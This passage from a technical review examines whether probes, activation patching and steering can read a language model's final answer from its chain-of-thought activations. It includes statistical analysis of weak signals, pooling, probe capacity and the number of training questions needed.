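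Two further attempts, one with the same reasoning model and one with Llama-3.1-8B, failed their checks before producing any statistics. Llama-3.1-8B went through the options from A to D and then wrote its conclusion without a letter, so the next letter was weak evidence of its choice.

The next attempt, on Qwen3-8B, passed every check and gave the opposite result from DecisionDepth. The model answered MMLU questions with its reasoning mode on. Han and colleagues trained attention probes that read the whole prefix, using questions from MMLU-Redux, and tested them on 467 separate MMLU questions. The final-answer target was the model's own answer, right or wrong, and the next-mention target was the first option letter in the next 64 tokens. Han and colleagues scored the probes only at positions where the two targets differed.

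| Layer | Next mention, points above baseline | Final answer, points above baseline | Difference (97.5% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 | 23.0 | 62.8 | −39.8 (−45.9 to −33.6) |
| 31 | 17.3 | 57.6 | −40.3 (−46.7 to −33.9) |

The baseline for each target is the accuracy from always choosing its most common letter. At layer 22, the scores correspond to roughly 52% accuracy for the next mention and 90% for the final answer. Han and colleagues grade this result as pre-specified for one model, because they fixed the rules in advance, but only after earlier attempts had failed.

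The comparison favours the final answer because it stays the same throughout a chain, while the next mention keeps changing. Always guessing the best single letter for each question would predict the next mention only 57.7% of the time. The next mention was also much harder to predict than on DecisionDepth, where the name began at the next token. Here it could be up to 64 tokens away, well beyond the distance at which Tele-Lens predicted tokens well. These differences could account for much of the reversal.

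They can't explain why the final answer was so readable. Han and colleagues later added several analyses, which suggest that the probe was detecting the model's own choice. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the gold answer 11.5% of the time. A rule that repeated the most recently mentioned letter scored only 17.5 points above baseline.

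At positions before the model had mentioned any option letter, the probe was still 40.2 points above baseline. This may not reflect an early belief, because a model can write "nitrogen" long before it writes "B", and the probe may have read a conclusion already stated in the text. Like the attention probes of Boppana and colleagues, it could also have combined evidence that the model had not yet combined. The result does show that not every successful final-answer probe is reading an imminent mention, since the final answer and the next option mentioned always differed at these positions.

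### Probes that failed to train

The reversal could come from the model, the task, the positions or the reader, because all of them changed at once. To separate the effects of model and task, Han and colleagues tried two models on two tasks, with the same kind of attention probe and the same rules for choosing positions:

| Model | DecisionDepth | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | No statistics: next-mention probes did not train | Final answer more readable (exploratory) |
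| Qwen3-8B | No statistics: probes failed the training check | Final answer more readable (pre-specified for one model) |

In a preliminary check on DecisionDepth with Qwen3.5-4B, training loss fell for only 2 of 12 next-mention probes. With Qwen3-8B, training loss rose over training for one next-mention probe at each layer. That model's next-mention probes ended with losses between 1.80 and 1.91, above the log 6 ≈ 1.79 that comes from guessing evenly among six candidates. The final-answer probes had lower training losses, between 1.00 and 1.64.

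The smaller probes had already predicted the next mention on DecisionDepth with 96.6% accuracy from Qwen3.5-4B's activations, so at least in that model the information was there. If Han and colleagues had computed accuracies for the untrained probes anyway, the next mention would probably have looked unreadable and the final answer dominant, which would have seemed to show that the reversal had nothing to do with the task. An untrained probe's failure therefore doesn't show whether the activations carry the information.

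Stalled training mainly affects attention probes and other nonlinear probes. The training loss of an ordinary linear probe has no false minima, so standard methods reliably get close to its lowest value. A linear probe can still fail because it has too few training examples or the wrong regularization penalty, but researchers can rule out stalled training fairly easily.

On MMLU with Qwen3.5-4B, some preliminary training checks also failed. Han and colleagues then wrote a new protocol under which they reported the checks without enforcing them, and they grade the result as exploratory. At layer 19, the next mention was 35.6 points less readable than the final answer, close to the result for Qwen3-8B. At layer 27, the difference averaged only 10.8 points, but one of the three final-answer probes had not improved during training. In the run with that probe, the next mention was more readable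 by 34.5 points, while in the other two runs the final answer was more readable by 31.8 and 35.2 points.

On the 415 questions that both models answered, their earlier-layer results differed by less than one point, with an interval from −6.9 to 5.2. The choice of model is therefore unlikely to have a large effect on the MMLU results, though Han and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the two models to be equivalent. The effect of the task remains unknown because there are no valid results on DecisionDepth.

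### Changing the activation

To test whether Qwen3.5-4B uses what the probes read, Han and colleagues steered it at layer 20 in the direction that most shifted the probe's output toward another candidate. They first checked the method where the model writes its answer, because steering there should easily have changed the answer. It didn't change in any of 400 cases, so they called the experiment uninterpretable.

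Because the check failed, this experiment can't count against successful steering elsewhere. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) reported in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, an earlier version of *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, that steering could change answers. Han and colleagues explicitly decline to use their own failure as evidence against that finding.

Dalton had similar trouble with carries in addition. Linear probes could read whether a column received a carry, but steering along the probes' directions did not change the sum correctly. Replacing the activations of eight tokens with those from a problem with the opposite carry did not produce the predicted sum in any of 64 test pairs. The model may store carries across more tokens or in a nonlinear form, or the experiment may have intervened in the wrong place.

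In a second, exploratory experiment, Han and colleagues replaced the whole layer-20 activation just before one candidate's name with the activation from just before another candidate's name in the same chain. The model then named the other candidate 70.0% of the time, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. When the replacement came from before another mention of the original candidate, the model still named the original 98.2% of the time. The effect of the swap therefore depended on which candidate the model was about to name where the replacement was taken. However, this success is close to what one would expect, because a full activation has to contain most of what the model needs to write its next word.

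The final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped chains, compared with 0.3% without any intervention. Han and colleagues had not specified in advance how small a change would count as no effect. The low rate also doesn't show that the model had already decided, because after naming a different candidate it could still continue through the puzzle's rules and reach the same answer.

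## The answer signal may be present but weak

A linear probe may do little better than guessing even when a model's activations encode its favoured answer at every token. This happens when the answer changes each activation only slightly compared with how much activations vary for other reasons, such as the topic of the question or the next word.

### Signal strength and accuracy

Suppose a question has two options, A and B. A linear probe turns each activation into one number, its score. Scores for A cluster around one average and scores for B around another. The strength of the signal is

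δ = (average score for A − average score for B) / spread

where the spread is the standard deviation within each group. If the two groups are equally common and both follow a normal distribution with the same spread, the best threshold is halfway between the averages. Each average is then δ/2 standard deviations from the threshold, so

accuracy = Φ(δ/2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x.

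| δ | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 54% |
| 0.5 | 60% |
| 1 | 69% |
| 2 | 84% |
| 3 | 93% |

At a δ of 0.2, the two groups overlap almost completely. With the 500 questions of the Gemma experiment, chance alone can produce a probe accuracy of 54%. The weak middle-layer signal its author suspected could therefore easily have a δ of 0.2 and still go unnoticed.

δ also depends on the direction the probe reads. Suppose one entry of the activation contains the answer plus the topic of the question, and another entry contains only the topic. The answer changes only the first entry, but a probe that subtracts the second from the first removes the topic and gets a much larger δ. Trained probes seem to do this. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's study of patched activations, the probes' weights pointed well away from the difference between the two class averages, with a median cosine of 0.30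 in Llama and 0.23 in Qwen. They explain that a probe can give weight to some entries only to cancel noise.

### Pooling many faint signals

If the same faint signal is at many tokens, averaging their scores leaves the distance between A and B unchanged but reduces the noise. For n tokens whose noise has a correlation of ρ between any two of them,

pooled δ = δ × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ))

If the noise is independent across tokens, ρ is zero and averaging 100 tokens multiplies δ by ten, from 0.2 to 2, which is why the pooled probe in the earlier example went from 54% to 84%. But tokens from one chain of thought share a lot of their noise, and averaging can't remove the shared part. In the cyclist question, for example, every token carries some information about the topic.

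| Tokens pooled | Accuracy, independent noise | Accuracy, noise correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 10 | 62% | 59% |
| 100 | 84% | 62% |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 62% |

A correlation of only 0.1 between the noise in different tokens removes most of the benefit of pooling. However many tokens the probe pools, δ can't exceed 0.2/√0.1, or about 0.63. If faint signals explain the 88% accuracy of Boppana and colleagues' attention probe, the noise must be fairly independent across tokens, or the probe must have found a direction in which the shared noise cancels.

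### Many features in one activation

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, review one reason why an activation is noisy. A feature is a property of the text, such as "mentions a dog", and superposition means that a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions. In the usual model, each feature has a direction w, and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value f. A space of 4,000 dimensions has room for only 4,000 directions at right angles, so with more features than that, some directions overlap. A probe with weights v that looks for the answer then gets

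v · h = (v · w_answer) × f_answer + Σ (v · wⱼ) × fⱼ + v · rest

The sum over the other features is called cross-talk, and "rest" is whatever the features don't explain. Cross-talk adds to the spread and so lowers δ.

This overlap has a minimum. If d directions of length 1 share m dimensions, the squared overlaps between one direction and all the others add up to at least (d − m)/m on average. If 40,000 features share 4,000 dimensions as evenly as possible, this total is 9. If 1% of the features are active at a time, each with a random value of +1 or −1, the cross-talk has a variance of 0.09 and a standard deviation of 0.3. An answer stored at full strength, as +1 or −1, then has a δ of 6.7, and a linear probe would almost never miss it. But an answer stored as +0.03 or −0.03 has a δ of 0.2.

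So with these invented numbers, superposition hides an answer only if the model also stores it much more weakly than its other active features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) supports this, finding that the number of features a model can store and linear probes can recover may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. But its definition of recovery allows a fixed error in each feature, which could hide a faint one. According to Shi and colleagues, the number of dimensions known to be enough grows with the inverse square of the allowed error, so reading a signal ten times as faint could take up to 100 times as many dimensions.

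A nonlinear reader can remove some cross-talk. In Shi and colleagues' smallest example, two features share one dimension, and one raises the activation while the other lowers it. If each is on 5% of the time, a reader that sets negative numbers to zero recovers about 95% of the variance in each feature's value, while a weighted sum recovers at most half. They conclude that a low linear-probe score doesn't necessarily mean a feature is absent. But the example overstates the problem for answer probes, which only have to pick an option, because a weighted sum with a threshold would be enough to tell whether each feature is on, except when both are.

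### Answers the next token doesn't need

Training may also give a model little reason to store an answer strongly before it has to write it. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, distinguish three ways in which a transformer can learn to represent a feature at a given token:

- Direct learning: the feature helps predict the next token.
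- Pre-caching: the feature helps predict later tokens, which can retrieve it through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the feature is useful at other positions, and it appears here too because the model uses the same weights everywhere.

A model gets little or no direct training to represent an answer it won't write for another 200 tokens, so it probably represents that answer less well than a feature the next token depends on.

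Rofin and colleagues tested this on sequences with a random first half and a second half that repeats the first half's most frequent token. Knowing which token leads doesn't help predict the random half. When they blocked both pre-caching and circuit sharing during training, linear probes identified the leading token much less accurately in the random half.

They then trained a transformer on Othello and compared squares that affect the next legal moves with squares that don't. Linear probes read the first kind better. They also measured how far training had pushed the model toward representing each kind of square. The 95% interval was 12.1 to 19.1 for the first kind and 4.4 to 10.1 for the second. The experiment supports the general idea, but it doesn't show how weak the signal for an unneeded answer would be in a large language model.

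Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, studied pre-caching, in which a model computes features at one token specifically to help predict later ones. They trained some models without optimizing the computation at each token to help with later tokens. Their results mostly suggested that models compute features to predict the next token, and that the same features are also useful for later tokens. Pre-caching increased with model size, which could help explain why answers are easier to read early in a model as large as DeepSeek-R1.

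### Moving single activations into another run

Activation patching can test what an activation contains without a probe. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) used it on the 1,319 grade-school math problems in the GSM8K test set. They copied one activation at a time from a chain of thought into the same layer of a run where the model answered directly, at the last prompt token. They tried every token of the chain at about half the layers and counted a patch as successful if the text that followed ended in the correct answer.

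| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct with a chain of thought | 84.6% | 89.2% |
| Correct when answering directly | 8.7% | 19.8% |
| At least one patch gives the correct answer | 99.5% | 99.7% |

The last row is less impressive than it looks because each problem gets thousands of attempts. A typical Llama chain has about 170 tokens, which gives roughly 2,700 patches across 16 layers. On 100 problems, Mehrafarin and colleagues took the roughly 65,000 patches that had worked and replaced each activation with a random vector of the same length. The model still reached the correct answer 20.7% of the time, or about 135 times per problem on average. The random vectors contained no information about the problems, yet they may well recover the answers to many of them at least once.

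Mehrafarin and colleagues started from patches that had already worked, so almost any change would have lowered the success rate from 100%. This weakens their interpretation of the drop to 20.7% as evidence that the content of the activation matters. Over all patches, Llama's success rate was only 19.6% in the early layers and about 30% in the middle and late ones. A fair comparison would also test random vectors where the real patch had failed.

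The differences between tokens are better evidence that content matters. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches from numbers used in a calculation.

Successful patches were also more common in chains that ended correctly. In a random pair of one correct and one incorrect chain, the correct chain has the higher share of successful patches 82% of the time. In the incorrect chains, an average of 12.6% of patches (median 8.1%) still led to the correct answer. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that even a failing chain contains representations sufficient for the correct answer, but that these are "neither consistently propagated nor dominant". On this reading, the answer is present but a stronger signal overrides it. However, problem difficulty could produce the same pattern. Models fail more often on hard problems, and patched runs would also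 be less likely to reach the answer on those problems, whatever the activation contained.

### Whether a successful patch contains the answer

The patched run still has the whole problem in its prompt and up to 400 tokens to solve it. In one example, an oven set to 450 degrees heats to 468, and the question is what setting would give 520. In its chain of thought, Llama multiplied instead of dividing and got 541. After the activation from the word "temperature" in that chain was patched into the direct run, Llama wrote out 468/450 = 1.04 and 520/1.04 = 500, which is the right answer. The activation may have supplied a plan or an intermediate result, or just made the model calculate instead of guessing, so it didn't need to contain 500.

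What the model wrote after each patch suggests that this is typical:

| Text after the patch (Llama) | Correct |
|---|---|
| Full reasoning in words | 62.5% |
| Mostly equations | 51.8% |
| One short step of reasoning | 36.6% |
| Only a final answer | 10.8% |

When the model answered immediately, its accuracy was barely higher than the 8.7% it had without a patch. If the activations held finished answers, its immediate answers should have been much more accurate.

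Llama's success rate with patches fell from 33.6% in the first quarter of the chain to 22.0% in the last, where patches should have worked better because the answer is usually in the text by then. However, immediate answers improved to 15.3% in the last quarter, so late activations may sometimes carry the answer itself.

Another experiment shows that an intervention can succeed without containing any answer. In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a few active features from a large learned set. They looked for features that were more active when a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. They then told the model to answer directly and boosted one of these features at the first generated token only. They used the same feature for every question,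 so it couldn't hold the answer to any of them.

On GSM8K, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% it reached with a normal chain of thought. The average response grew from 17 tokens to 83. Gemma-3-4B went from 8.4% to 74.0%. On GPQA, where a chain of thought didn't help these models, Llama's accuracy stayed at about 28%. The intervention helped on the benchmark where a chain of thought helps, as one would expect if many of the successful patches on GSM8K merely got the model to reason step by step.

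### Directions built from successful patches

In their follow-up, Mehrafarin and Konstas called an activation "recovering" if patching it led to the correct answer and "failed" if it didn't. Their probes distinguished the two with an AUC of 0.84 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen. If the probe scores for each group are normally distributed with equal spread, AUC = Φ(δ/√2), where δ is the distance between the group means in standard deviations. This gives a δ of about 1.4 in Llama and 1.2 in Qwen. That is a strong signal, but the probe predicts only whether an activation will help, and that label is the same whether the answer is 20 or 500.

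Different tasks share part of this signal. Probes trained on one task beat chance on another in 587 of 600 task pairs for each model, although the average AUC fell to 0.66 in Llama and 0.63 in Qwen.

Mehrafarin and Konstas then built a direction for each question. They averaged the recovering activations from its chain (c⁺) and the failed ones (c⁻) and combined them:

d = c⁺ − 0.5 × c⁻

Rotating the activation at the last prompt token to point along d, without changing its length, raised the direct run's average accuracy over 25 tasks from 46% to 85% in Llama and from 52% to 86% in Qwen. Normal chains of thought reached 69% and 77% and used more than ten times as many tokens. Rotating toward c⁻ instead lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%.

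The researchers used the gold answer to choose the activations, so these results are weaker evidence of a hidden solution than they appear. Every activation in c⁺ had already produced the correct answer to that question when patched in alone. Their average, used without c⁻, gave the correct answer 80% of the time in Llama, so averaging didn't reveal an answer that was too weak for the individual activations to produce.

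The effect of this choice is clearest on questions with two possible answers. On a task about judging causes, 45% of Qwen's patches succeeded, and the linear probe could barely distinguish recovering activations from failed ones (AUC 0.52). Yet the directions raised accuracy from 56% to 86%. If some activations push the model toward "yes" and others toward "no", keeping only those that push toward the gold answer will give a useful direction even if the model favoured neither answer.

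Arithmetic is different, because the answer is a number and the model rarely hits it by luck. But there the model still wrote out short calculations, with an average of 39 to 66 tokens. The researchers also averaged the directions of all questions in a task and applied this one direction to every question:

| Model and task | Direct answer | Question's own direction | Task average |
|---|---|---|---|
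| Llama, GSM8K | 9% | 86% | 32% |
| Llama, multistep arithmetic | 0% | 82% | 48% |
| Qwen, GSM8K | 20% | 83% | 44% |
| Qwen, multistep arithmetic | 2% | 74% | 44% |

The task average provides about 30% to 60% of the gain, even though it can't contain the answer to an individual question. An average over all 25 tasks brought no improvement, and Mehrafarin and Konstas conclude from this that a useful direction is specific to its question. That seems right, but the question-specific information could be a first step, a relevant quantity or the final answer. So neither study shows that a weak signal of the final answer is present throughout the chain of thought.

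### What a weak signal predicts

If the signal is weak rather than absent, a probe's accuracy should be slightly above chance on any new set of questions. Detecting this difference takes a large test set. A researcher needs about 1,400 test questions for an accuracy of 54% to be three standard errors above 50%. The probe must also have had enough training examples to find the right direction.

If the signal is weak, pooling more tokens should also raise accuracy, up to the limit set by the noise the tokens share. If the model hasn't formed an answer and the text gives no hint of it, pooling 100 tokens gives the same 50% accuracy as reading one. A rise in accuracy is harder to interpret, because a pooled probe may combine facts that the model has kept separate.

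The probe's most confident readings can show whether a signal is faint everywhere or strong at a few tokens. Suppose the answer to a two-option question is perfectly readable at one token in ten and absent from the rest. Average accuracy is then 55%, almost the same as for a faint signal with a δ of 0.2 at every token. But among the tenth of tokens where the probe is most confident, accuracy would be close to 100% in the first case and about 60% in the second.

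Researchers can use planted signals, like those of Han and colleagues, to put an upper limit on how strong an undetected signal might be, at least if it is stored in the same form as the planted ones.

Patching could provide a more direct test if the receiving run were unable to solve the problem. *Future Lens* (2023) used a suitable design, moving activations into a completely different context to study how far ahead a single activation encodes the coming text. A researcher could move an activation from the cyclist's chain of thought into a prompt that lists 18, 20 and 22 but doesn't mention the cyclist, and record the probability of each number before the model writes anything. A faint answer may be too weak to change the model's first choice, but over many questions it should raise the probability of the favoured option by a small and consistent amount. The activation would have to come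 from a point where the model was about to write something other than that option, because otherwise the increase could reflect only the upcoming word.

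## Too few questions to train a probe

A faint signal is also hard to learn. Training a linear probe means finding the direction in the activations that carries the answer. In the Gemma experiment, training had to find this direction in a space of about 5,000 dimensions using 500 questions. A probe can fail at this even when a linear probe with better weights would read the answer well.

### Why 100 tokens are not 100 examples

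The Gemma experiment had 50,000 activations per layer, 100 from each of 500 questions. These amount to far fewer independent examples for learning the answer, because activations from the same question have a lot in common. All the activations from the question about the cyclist have the label B, and all of them probably contain traces of cycling and speed. A probe trained on this question alone could predict B from either the answer signal or the traces of cycling. Another question about cycling with a different answer would help separate the two, but more tokens from the same question would not.

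A small set of questions contains many such coincidences. If the two answer letters are equally likely, at least five out of six questions about cycling will have the same correct letter 22% of the time. A probe trained on such questions will associate cycling with that letter and then make mistakes on new questions.

Extra tokens do help to average out noise that differs from token to token. Suppose the noise in any two tokens from one question has a correlation of ρ. If the answer lies in the same direction at every position, m tokens from each of N questions are worth about

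effective examples = N × m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For 500 questions with 100 tokens each, this gives 4,600 independent examples at a correlation of 0.1, 990 at 0.5 and 500 at 1. Nobody measured the correlation in the Gemma experiment, so its count of 500 is the cautious choice.

Activations from one chain are strongly correlated, which also affects testing. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore divided each task's questions into five groups and tested each probe only on the group it had not trained on.

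### Fitting any set of labels

In 1965, Thomas Cover worked out how many ways of labelling a set of points a linear classifier can fit. With two labels, N points have 2ᴺ possible labellings. If each point has p entries and the points have no special alignment, such as three on one line, then

labellings that fit = 2 × (C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, p))

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives 14 that fit. The other two are the exclusive-or and its reverse.

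*Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) outlines the proof, which adds points one at a time. If the boundary between the two labels can pass through the new point, a slight tilt puts the point on either side, so one old labelling becomes two. Otherwise it stays one. Making the boundary pass through a given point uses up one dimension, so

fits(N + 1, p) = fits(N, p) + fits(N, p − 1)

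A linear probe on a vector with 5,000 entries can fit every labelling of up to 5,001 points and exactly half the labellings of 10,002 points. The fraction it can fit falls abruptly near 10,002 points. According to *McCulloch-Pitts brains and pseudorandom functions* (2016), a probe can almost certainly fit a random labelling if the number of points is noticeably less than twice the number of entries.

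Each Gemma probe trained on about 333 questions. With one token per question, a probe could have fitted any set of answers, even random ones, so perfect accuracy on the training questions would not be evidence that it had found a belief. If tokens from the same question were in both the training and test sets, the probe could even score far above 50% on the test when the answer letters were random, because those tokens resemble each other.

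### What ridge regularisation does, and what it costs

When a linear probe can fit its training labels perfectly, ordinary logistic regression has no best solution, because larger weights always lower the loss further. For random labels, *The phase transition for the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate* (2018) puts the threshold for a perfect fit at one entry for every two examples. The Gemma experiment had about 15 entries per training question. Adding a ridge penalty on large weights gives the regression a single best solution.

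It also prevents a sharp rise in errors when the number of examples is close to the number of entries. On the artificial data in *Generalization error in high-dimensional perceptrons* (2020), the error at that point reached 50%, no better than guessing. Stronger penalties removed this peak but gave worse results when there were many examples.

One reason is that a strong penalty stops a probe from cancelling noise. As in the earlier example, a probe can remove the topic from one entry by subtracting another entry that contains only the topic. But if the answer is only +0.1 or −0.1 and the topic signal has a standard deviation of 1, this takes large weights, which the penalty discourages. For a probe that minimises squared error with unlimited training data, the signal strength works out as

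δ = 0.2 × (1 + λ) / λ

| Penalty λ | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 86% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 10 | 54% |

With few questions, a weak penalty lets the probe fit coincidences, while a strong one can keep it from separating an answer from the topic. Thrampoulidis, Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2020) note in *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* that, as the penalty approaches infinity, ridge regression classifies in the same way as a probe that averages the activations of each class.

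A ridge classifier was still a reasonable choice for the Gemma experiment. In *High Dimensional Classification via Regularized and Unregularized Empirical Risk Minimization*, Mai and Liao (2019) show that squared error, which ridge regression minimises, is the best loss for separating two Gaussian clusters in many dimensions, whatever the number of training examples.

### A learning curve

The averaging probe is simple enough that we can calculate how its accuracy depends on the number of questions. Assume there are two equally common answers, one activation from each of N independent questions, and a fixed direction along which the activations encode the answer. Assume also that the noise is isotropic, with a standard deviation of 1 in each of the p directions.

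The true difference between the two class averages then has length δ. The probe estimates it from N/2 activations per class, so each entry of the estimate has an error with a variance of 2/N + 2/N = 4/N. Over p entries, the squared errors add up to about 4p/N. The probe uses this estimate as its weights. On new activations, the average scores for A and B are δ² apart, and the scores within each class have a standard deviation of √(δ² + 4p/N). With a threshold halfway between the averages,

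accuracy ≈ Φ(δ² / (2√(δ² + 4p/N)))

For 5,000 dimensions, this gives:

| Training questions | δ = 1 | δ = 2 | δ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 | 53% | 60% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 54% | 66% | 80% |
| 5,000 | 59% | 76% | 89% |
| 50,000 | 66% | 83% | 93% |
| Unlimited | 69% | 84% | 93% |

Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that averaging is optimal for equally common classes with this kind of noise, so better training methods would not help much here.

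When questions are scarce, the formula simplifies to Φ(δ²√(N/p)/4). If the signal δ is halved, the probe then needs 16 times as many questions to compensate. A shortage of data therefore makes weak signals look weaker than they are.

Statisticians had the same problem when they tried to classify tumours from the activity of thousands of genes. *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules* shows that errors in the estimated class averages can make a classifier no better than guessing, even when the classes are perfectly separable. A later review, *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009), gives a condition for avoiding this, which also depends on the signal multiplied by √(N/p).

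### Chance in the test score

The number of questions also limits how precisely a researcher can measure accuracy. If the true accuracy is a, a test on n questions has a standard error of

√(a(1 − a)/n)

which is 2.2 percentage points for 500 questions at 50%. In the learning curve, 333 training questions turn a δ of 1 into an expected accuracy of 53%, which before rounding is only 1.1 standard errors above chance. So the Gemma experiment could easily have missed a signal that a well-trained probe would read with 69% accuracy.

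Testing at more token positions doesn't solve this, because the accuracies at 60 and 61 tokens before the end come from the same 500 questions and so tend to be too high or too low together. An accuracy of 53% at 20 consecutive positions is much weaker evidence than the same accuracy in 20 separate experiments.

### Real activations may need fewer questions

The learning curve probably underestimates accuracy on real activations, whose noise is far from isotropic. If all the noise lies in k of the 5,000 dimensions, k replaces p in the formula. With a δ of 2 and 333 questions, accuracy rises from 60% to 74% if 500 dimensions are noisy, and to 81% if only 100 are.

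Low-dimensional data also change Cover's count. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (Häberle and Bölcskei, 2026) shows that the number of points at which most labellings stop fitting depends on how many dimensions the data span rather than how many entries each point has. If activations spanned only 100 dimensions, most labellings would stop fitting at about 200 questions, so a probe could not fit arbitrary labels for 333.

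Uneven noise can also make learning harder. Suppose one uninformative entry has a standard deviation of 50 and the others have 1. With 333 questions and a δ of 2, this entry would lower the averaging probe's accuracy to about 50%. Rescaling every entry to the same spread prevents this. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) rescales entries this way before training probes for the answer letters A to D on a vision-language model, because accuracy could otherwise depend more on the scale of the activations than on whether they contain the answer.

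Measured learning curves support the more optimistic view, at least for some properties. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes on 10 to 590 artificial conversations, mostly with the same Gemma-3-27B model. The probes pooled all the tokens in a conversation to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies, or replies that follow the user's instruction.

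Probes for high-stakes situations, trained on conversations generated from detailed instructions, had an average AUROC of about 0.80 with 10 examples, 0.92 with 80 and 0.93 with 590. An isotropic curve for 5,000 dimensions that passes through 0.92 at 80 examples would be at about 0.70 with 10 examples and close to 1 with 590. The real curve rises and flattens sooner. The early rise suggests a low effective dimension, but the flattening may be partly due to differences between the artificial training conversations and the test data.

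Probes for instruction following needed much more data than probes for high-stakes situations or harmful replies. Checkervarty measures this by the half-gain size, the number of examples that gives half the total improvement. The median was 164 for instruction following and 22 for each of the other two properties. When a probe was trained and tested on a single kind of conversation, all three properties needed only about 7 to 17 examples. Instruction following needed more data overall because examples of one kind of instruction failure did little to help the probe detect the others.

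The same may be true of answers. A direction that separates A from B on physics questions may not work on law questions, and a varied benchmark then needs examples from every subject. Checkervarty estimates how many times the single-kind number a mixed set requires:

multiplier = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

Here K is the number of kinds and T is the AUROC of a probe trained on one kind and tested on the others. MMLU-Pro has 14 subject areas. If answers transferred between them as poorly as instruction following did on real conversations (T = 0.59), the multiplier would be about 12, and getting half the improvement would take roughly 80 to 200 questions. The 333 training questions would then have been enough to see a clear effect. But the starting point for this estimate comes from properties that probes can read almost perfectly, and a probe would need more questions to pick up a faint answer signal.

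Some studies find that probes have limited transfer to new tasks or datasets. Mehrafarin and Konstas's probes for successful patches in Llama averaged an AUROC of 0.71 on other tasks with the same type of reasoning and 0.65 on tasks with a different type. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) tested probes for language learners' proficiency on new collections of texts and attributes their failure to reliance on cues such as language and topic. Training on more questions from one source may therefore raise a probe's accuracy on that source without helping it detect a general answer signal.

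Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes with only 1 to 10 examples of the property they wanted to detect. Adding many examples without the property raised the AUC by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonest answers, compared with balanced training. The learning-curve argument explains why the gain is limited. The error variance per entry is 1/N₁ + 1/N₂ for classes of size N₁ and N₂. With five positive examples, going from five negative examples to 1,750 cuts the variance from 0.4 to about 0.2, and adding more negatives can't bring it below 0.2. Larger models tended to need fewer positive examples, although spam is an easy property for a language model to represent.

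### Training settings

A probe can also fail because training never gets close to the best weights, however many questions there are. Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on the same DeepSeek-R1 data with nine combinations of two settings. The learning rate controls the size of each training step, and weight decay pulls the weights toward zero, much like a ridge penalty. The table gives the accuracy of the best layer for each combination:

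| Learning rate | Weight decay 0.1 | Weight decay 0.01 | Weight decay 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 74.94% | 86.13% | 87.98% |
| 0.0001 | 76.19% | 79.15% | 79.48% |
| 0.00001 | 25.52% | 25.53% | 25.49% |

At the lowest learning rate, the probes hardly learned anything. Training took roughly 1,500 steps, assuming at most 4,752 training questions, 64 examples per step, and 20 passes through the data with one prefix per question in each pass. Adam, a common training method, moves each weight by about the learning rate per step, so a weight could move by only about 0.015 in total. Anyone who tried only this learning rate might have concluded that DeepSeek-R1's activations did not contain the answer.

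The weakest weight decay gave the best result. If the probe's main problem had been fitting coincidences in too few questions, stronger weight decay should have helped. The best combination of settings is also at the edge of the range Boppana and colleagues tried, so other settings might work better. They report scores on the test questions, so choosing the best of nine combinations inflates the best score slightly, but not enough to explain a gap of 62 percentage points.

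Suitable settings also vary a great deal between models. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) trained linear probes to predict whether a model would answer correctly. For the GSM8K math problems, it used a learning rate of 0.01 for one model and 0.00001 for another, even though both have activations with 4,096 entries. This is another reason to doubt the exact score of Boppana and colleagues' linear probe, which reused the attention probe's settings. The Gemma experiment avoided the problem by using a ridge classifier.

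### Evidence from larger training sets

The linear probe on DeepSeek-R1 stayed near chance even though it had roughly ten times as many questions as the Gemma experiment. In the two-option learning curve, increasing the number of questions from 333 to 5,000 raises accuracy from 60% to 76% for a δ of 2, which would be hard to miss. For a δ of 0.5, accuracy rises only from 51% to 52%, although the best possible is 60%. The result is therefore good evidence against a strong answer signal in one fixed direction at the majority of tokens, but weak evidence against a faint one.

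The attention probe reached 88% after learning from the same questions, so a lack of questions can't be the whole reason the linear probe failed. The shortage may still have contributed, because pooling also makes a signal easier to learn. Much of the learning curve's rise has happened by N = 4p/δ². For 5,000 dimensions, this is 500,000 questions at a δ of 0.2 and 5,000 at a δ of 2. If pooling raised the signal that much, a direction that was impossible to learn from single tokens could become learnable from the same questions.

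More training data also didn't make early answers readable in Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems. Even with 10,000 training problems each, probes applied before the chain of thought could barely read values that needed two or more calculations. The same number of problems was enough for probes to read those values during the chain of thought.

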